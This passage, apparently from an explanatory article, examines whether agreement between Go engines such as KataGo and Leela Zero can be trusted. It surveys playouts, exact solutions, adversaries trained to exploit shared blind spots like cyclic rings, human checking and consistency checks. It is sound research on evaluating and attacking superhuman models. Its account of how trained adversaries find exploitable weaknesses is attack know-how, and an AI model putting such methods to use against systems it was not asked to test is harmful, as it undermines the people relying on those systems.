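| Playing the position out | The favoured side can lose to that opponent | Limits how often that opponent is likely to win |
| Exact solution | The verdict is wrong | The verdict is correct |
| Engine trained by another method | One of the engines is wrong | Both may still share the error |
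| Adversary trained against the verdict | The engines have an exploitable weakness | This attempt failed |
| Human inspection of a refutation | The verdict is wrong, if the person reads it correctly | A better refutation may exist |
| Consistency checks | At least one related verdict is wrong | The engine obeyed the rules tested |

#### Playing the position out

If the side the engines favour wins 299 playouts in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 1% of further playouts against the same opponent. An opponent that is stronger or plays unusual moves might do much better. If engines with the same blind spot play both sides, neither is likely to attack the ring, so the playouts may appear to confirm the engines' mistaken judgement.

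Ju and colleagues used a more demanding opponent, the cyclic adversary. A loss in such a test still doesn't prove that the original judgement was wrong, because the engine may have been winning at first and blundered later. Someone has to review the game to find where the engine's position became lost.

#### Proving the result

An exact solution considers every reply that could matter, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) gives computer proofs for small boards under the rule that forbids repeating an earlier position. On a 5 by 5 board, Black can start in the centre and win even if White receives 24.5 extra points, which means Black can take the whole board. White has five replies on the board, counting symmetrical moves as one. The program refuted each in under 90 seconds on 192 processor threads, expanding between 1.3 and 2.3 billion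 positions.

The paper also covers 5 by 6 and 3 by 10 boards, which have only 30 points each. The original adversary set up its rings only on boards of at least 144 points, and the misjudged position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand was on a 121-point board. Wu has called the 8 by 8 board "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved" because KataGo seems to find most of the best opening lines, but an engine's analysis can't replace a proof.

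Proofs are possible on the full 19 by 19 board if they settle only a local fight. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove a group can live. The program has to reach a position where the opponent could not capture the group even with any number of moves in a row. As it searches, it records the area of the board the proof depends on, called the relevance zone. An opponent's move outside the zone doesn't affect the proof, so the program can treat all such moves as a pass. The result holds on any board with the same stones inside the zone.

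The better of the two programs solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known Go book within five minutes each, using one graphics card. In one problem, it found a way to live that the book doesn't mention. The neural network guiding the search misjudged the first two moves of that solution, but the program still completed the proof. The network only affects which moves the program tries first, so its mistakes can waste time but can't make a finished proof false, and the proof can be trusted even if the network has the same blind spot as every other engine.

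A proof that one group lives doesn't settle who wins the game. In another problem, the program chose a way to live that the book rejects because it secures less territory. Shih and colleagues also didn't test large rings, which may be much harder than book problems because their escape routes can cover most of the board. Even a 49-point board can be difficult. In 7 by 7 Killall-Go, a variant where White wins by making a single living group, the whole game is one life-and-death problem. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still says only that many experts believe White wins.

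#### Training an engine differently

A second engine trained by another method is useful to the extent that it misjudges different positions from the first. The networks that learned from human games show that a new training method doesn't guarantee this. Population-based training might do better, but even if it produced an engine that judged rings correctly, the two methods could still share other errors.

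#### Training an adversary to break the verdict

Researchers can train an adversary against the engines that produced the judgement. This is the most powerful way to find unknown weaknesses, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that none exist.

Tseng and colleagues, for example, trained two new adversaries against the last of their nine defended networks, without using the earlier adversaries. At 512 visits, the new adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training had stopped helping, so the network might have seemed safe with that much search. But the final adversary of the original series won most of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

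An adversary's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computation an attacker would need to beat an engine at a chosen rate. A successful attack puts an upper limit on this amount, but no number of failed attacks can establish a lower limit, because there may be another method that needs less computation.

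An adversary's network can also provide a useful second opinion. In the 250 games where the first adversary tried to make KataGo pass, the adversary's value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. However, the value head learns to predict the winner of games against one particular engine, and that may not be the player who would win with best play.

#### Showing a refutation to a person

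People can often check a refutation they would not have found. Once an adversary has surrounded a ring, a Go player can follow the remaining moves and confirm the capture without trusting any engine.

This works best when the capture is close and forced. Wang and colleagues' expert chose positions with fairly decisive moves because players can keep postponing the outcome in many others. In a related comparison, the team replaced one game that involved an unusually complicated repeating fight. If the refutation is a long series of quiet moves, a person may find it no easier to judge than the original position.

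#### Checking an engine for consistency

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find a model's errors without knowing the right answers, by asking it related questions whose answers must be consistent. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, so an engine that evaluates the original and rotated positions very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

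"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its estimate by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 artificial positions. The estimate should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move is played, but it changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of 400,000 positions. In one of these, the recommended move reduced Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero.

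Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Stockfish, which searches differently, also failed every type of check, both with a neural network and with handwritten evaluation rules. Fluri and colleagues didn't report whether the two engines failed on the same positions.

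A better check than rotating the board is to break the ring without changing which groups are alive, as Wang and colleagues did in their pairs of positions. Rotation would probably reveal little, since a rotated ring is still a ring. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards in a pair very differently. This check can expose an error even if every available engine shares it, because it compares one engine's evaluations of two boards. But someone has to suspect that rings are a problem before thinking to break one.

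Fluri and colleagues warn that passing these checks doesn't rule out errors. Improving one kind of consistency also may not improve others. When they prompted GPT-4 to give consistent forecasts for a question and its opposite, large inconsistencies between those forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

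### What agreement does support

Two engines can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If tests show that KataGo misjudges at most 0.1% of positions picked at random from ordinary games, then KataGo and Leela Zero can't both misjudge more than 0.1% of them, no matter how correlated their errors are. This guarantee applies to such positions, but it comes from measuring KataGo's accuracy. Consulting Leela Zero can only strengthen it, by an amount that depends on how often both engines misjudge the same position.

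If separately built engines agree on a judgement, any error in it is unlikely to come from a programming bug or an accident in one training run, but it could still come from a weakness common to their training methods.

A player reviewing ordinary games can reasonably move on when the engines agree and look more closely when they disagree. But they should be much more cautious about an agreed verdict if the position contains a large ring, or if the opponent seems to have played strangely to create an unusual shape.

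### An experiment to measure its worth

Researchers could measure how reliable agreement is by giving several engines the same positions with known results. The panel could include KataGo networks from before and after its training on rings, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, the transformer and a network trained on human games. Each would judge every position three times, with no search, with a few thousand visits and with 100,000 visits.

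Each ordinary position should come from a different game, because positions from the same game are likely to produce related errors. Their results could come from local proofs or from solving simple endgames. Engines may use different scoring rules, so the set should leave out games decided by a point or two.

The adversarial positions should come from attacks on several engines, including Pelrine's games against Leela Zero. If they all came from KataGo's losses, the test would exaggerate KataGo's error rate relative to the others. The set should contain both safe and doomed rings, since an engine that calls every ring safe would be right every time if all the rings were safe and wrong every time if all were doomed. Each position should be paired with a nearly identical one in which the ring is broken. Researchers should report results separately for shapes that KataGo has trained on.

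Establishing the right answers for rings would take the most work. Researchers could start just before a capture, where a program can check every reply, and work backwards while the proof remains manageable. Strong players could independently label some of the harder positions, and the researchers could discard those on which the players disagree. No engine on the panel should be used to decide an answer. Some positions could use smaller boards to save computation, though Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 13 by 13 for work on these attacks.

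For each pair of engines, the results should show how often both were right, only one was wrong, and both were wrong, with ordinary positions and rings counted separately. The main comparison would be between the error rate of verdicts the two engines agree on and the error rate of each engine alone. If agreed verdicts about rings are wrong as often as KataGo's own, the second engine adds no protection there. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of agreed ring verdicts are wrong, researchers would need at least 299 independent agreed ring verdicts, all of them correct.

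In a second stage, another team would train an adversary with a computing budget fixed in advance, rewarding it only when all the engines in the panel misjudge the same position. This would measure how often an attacker with that budget can make all the engines err together, and would provide new positions for the common set.
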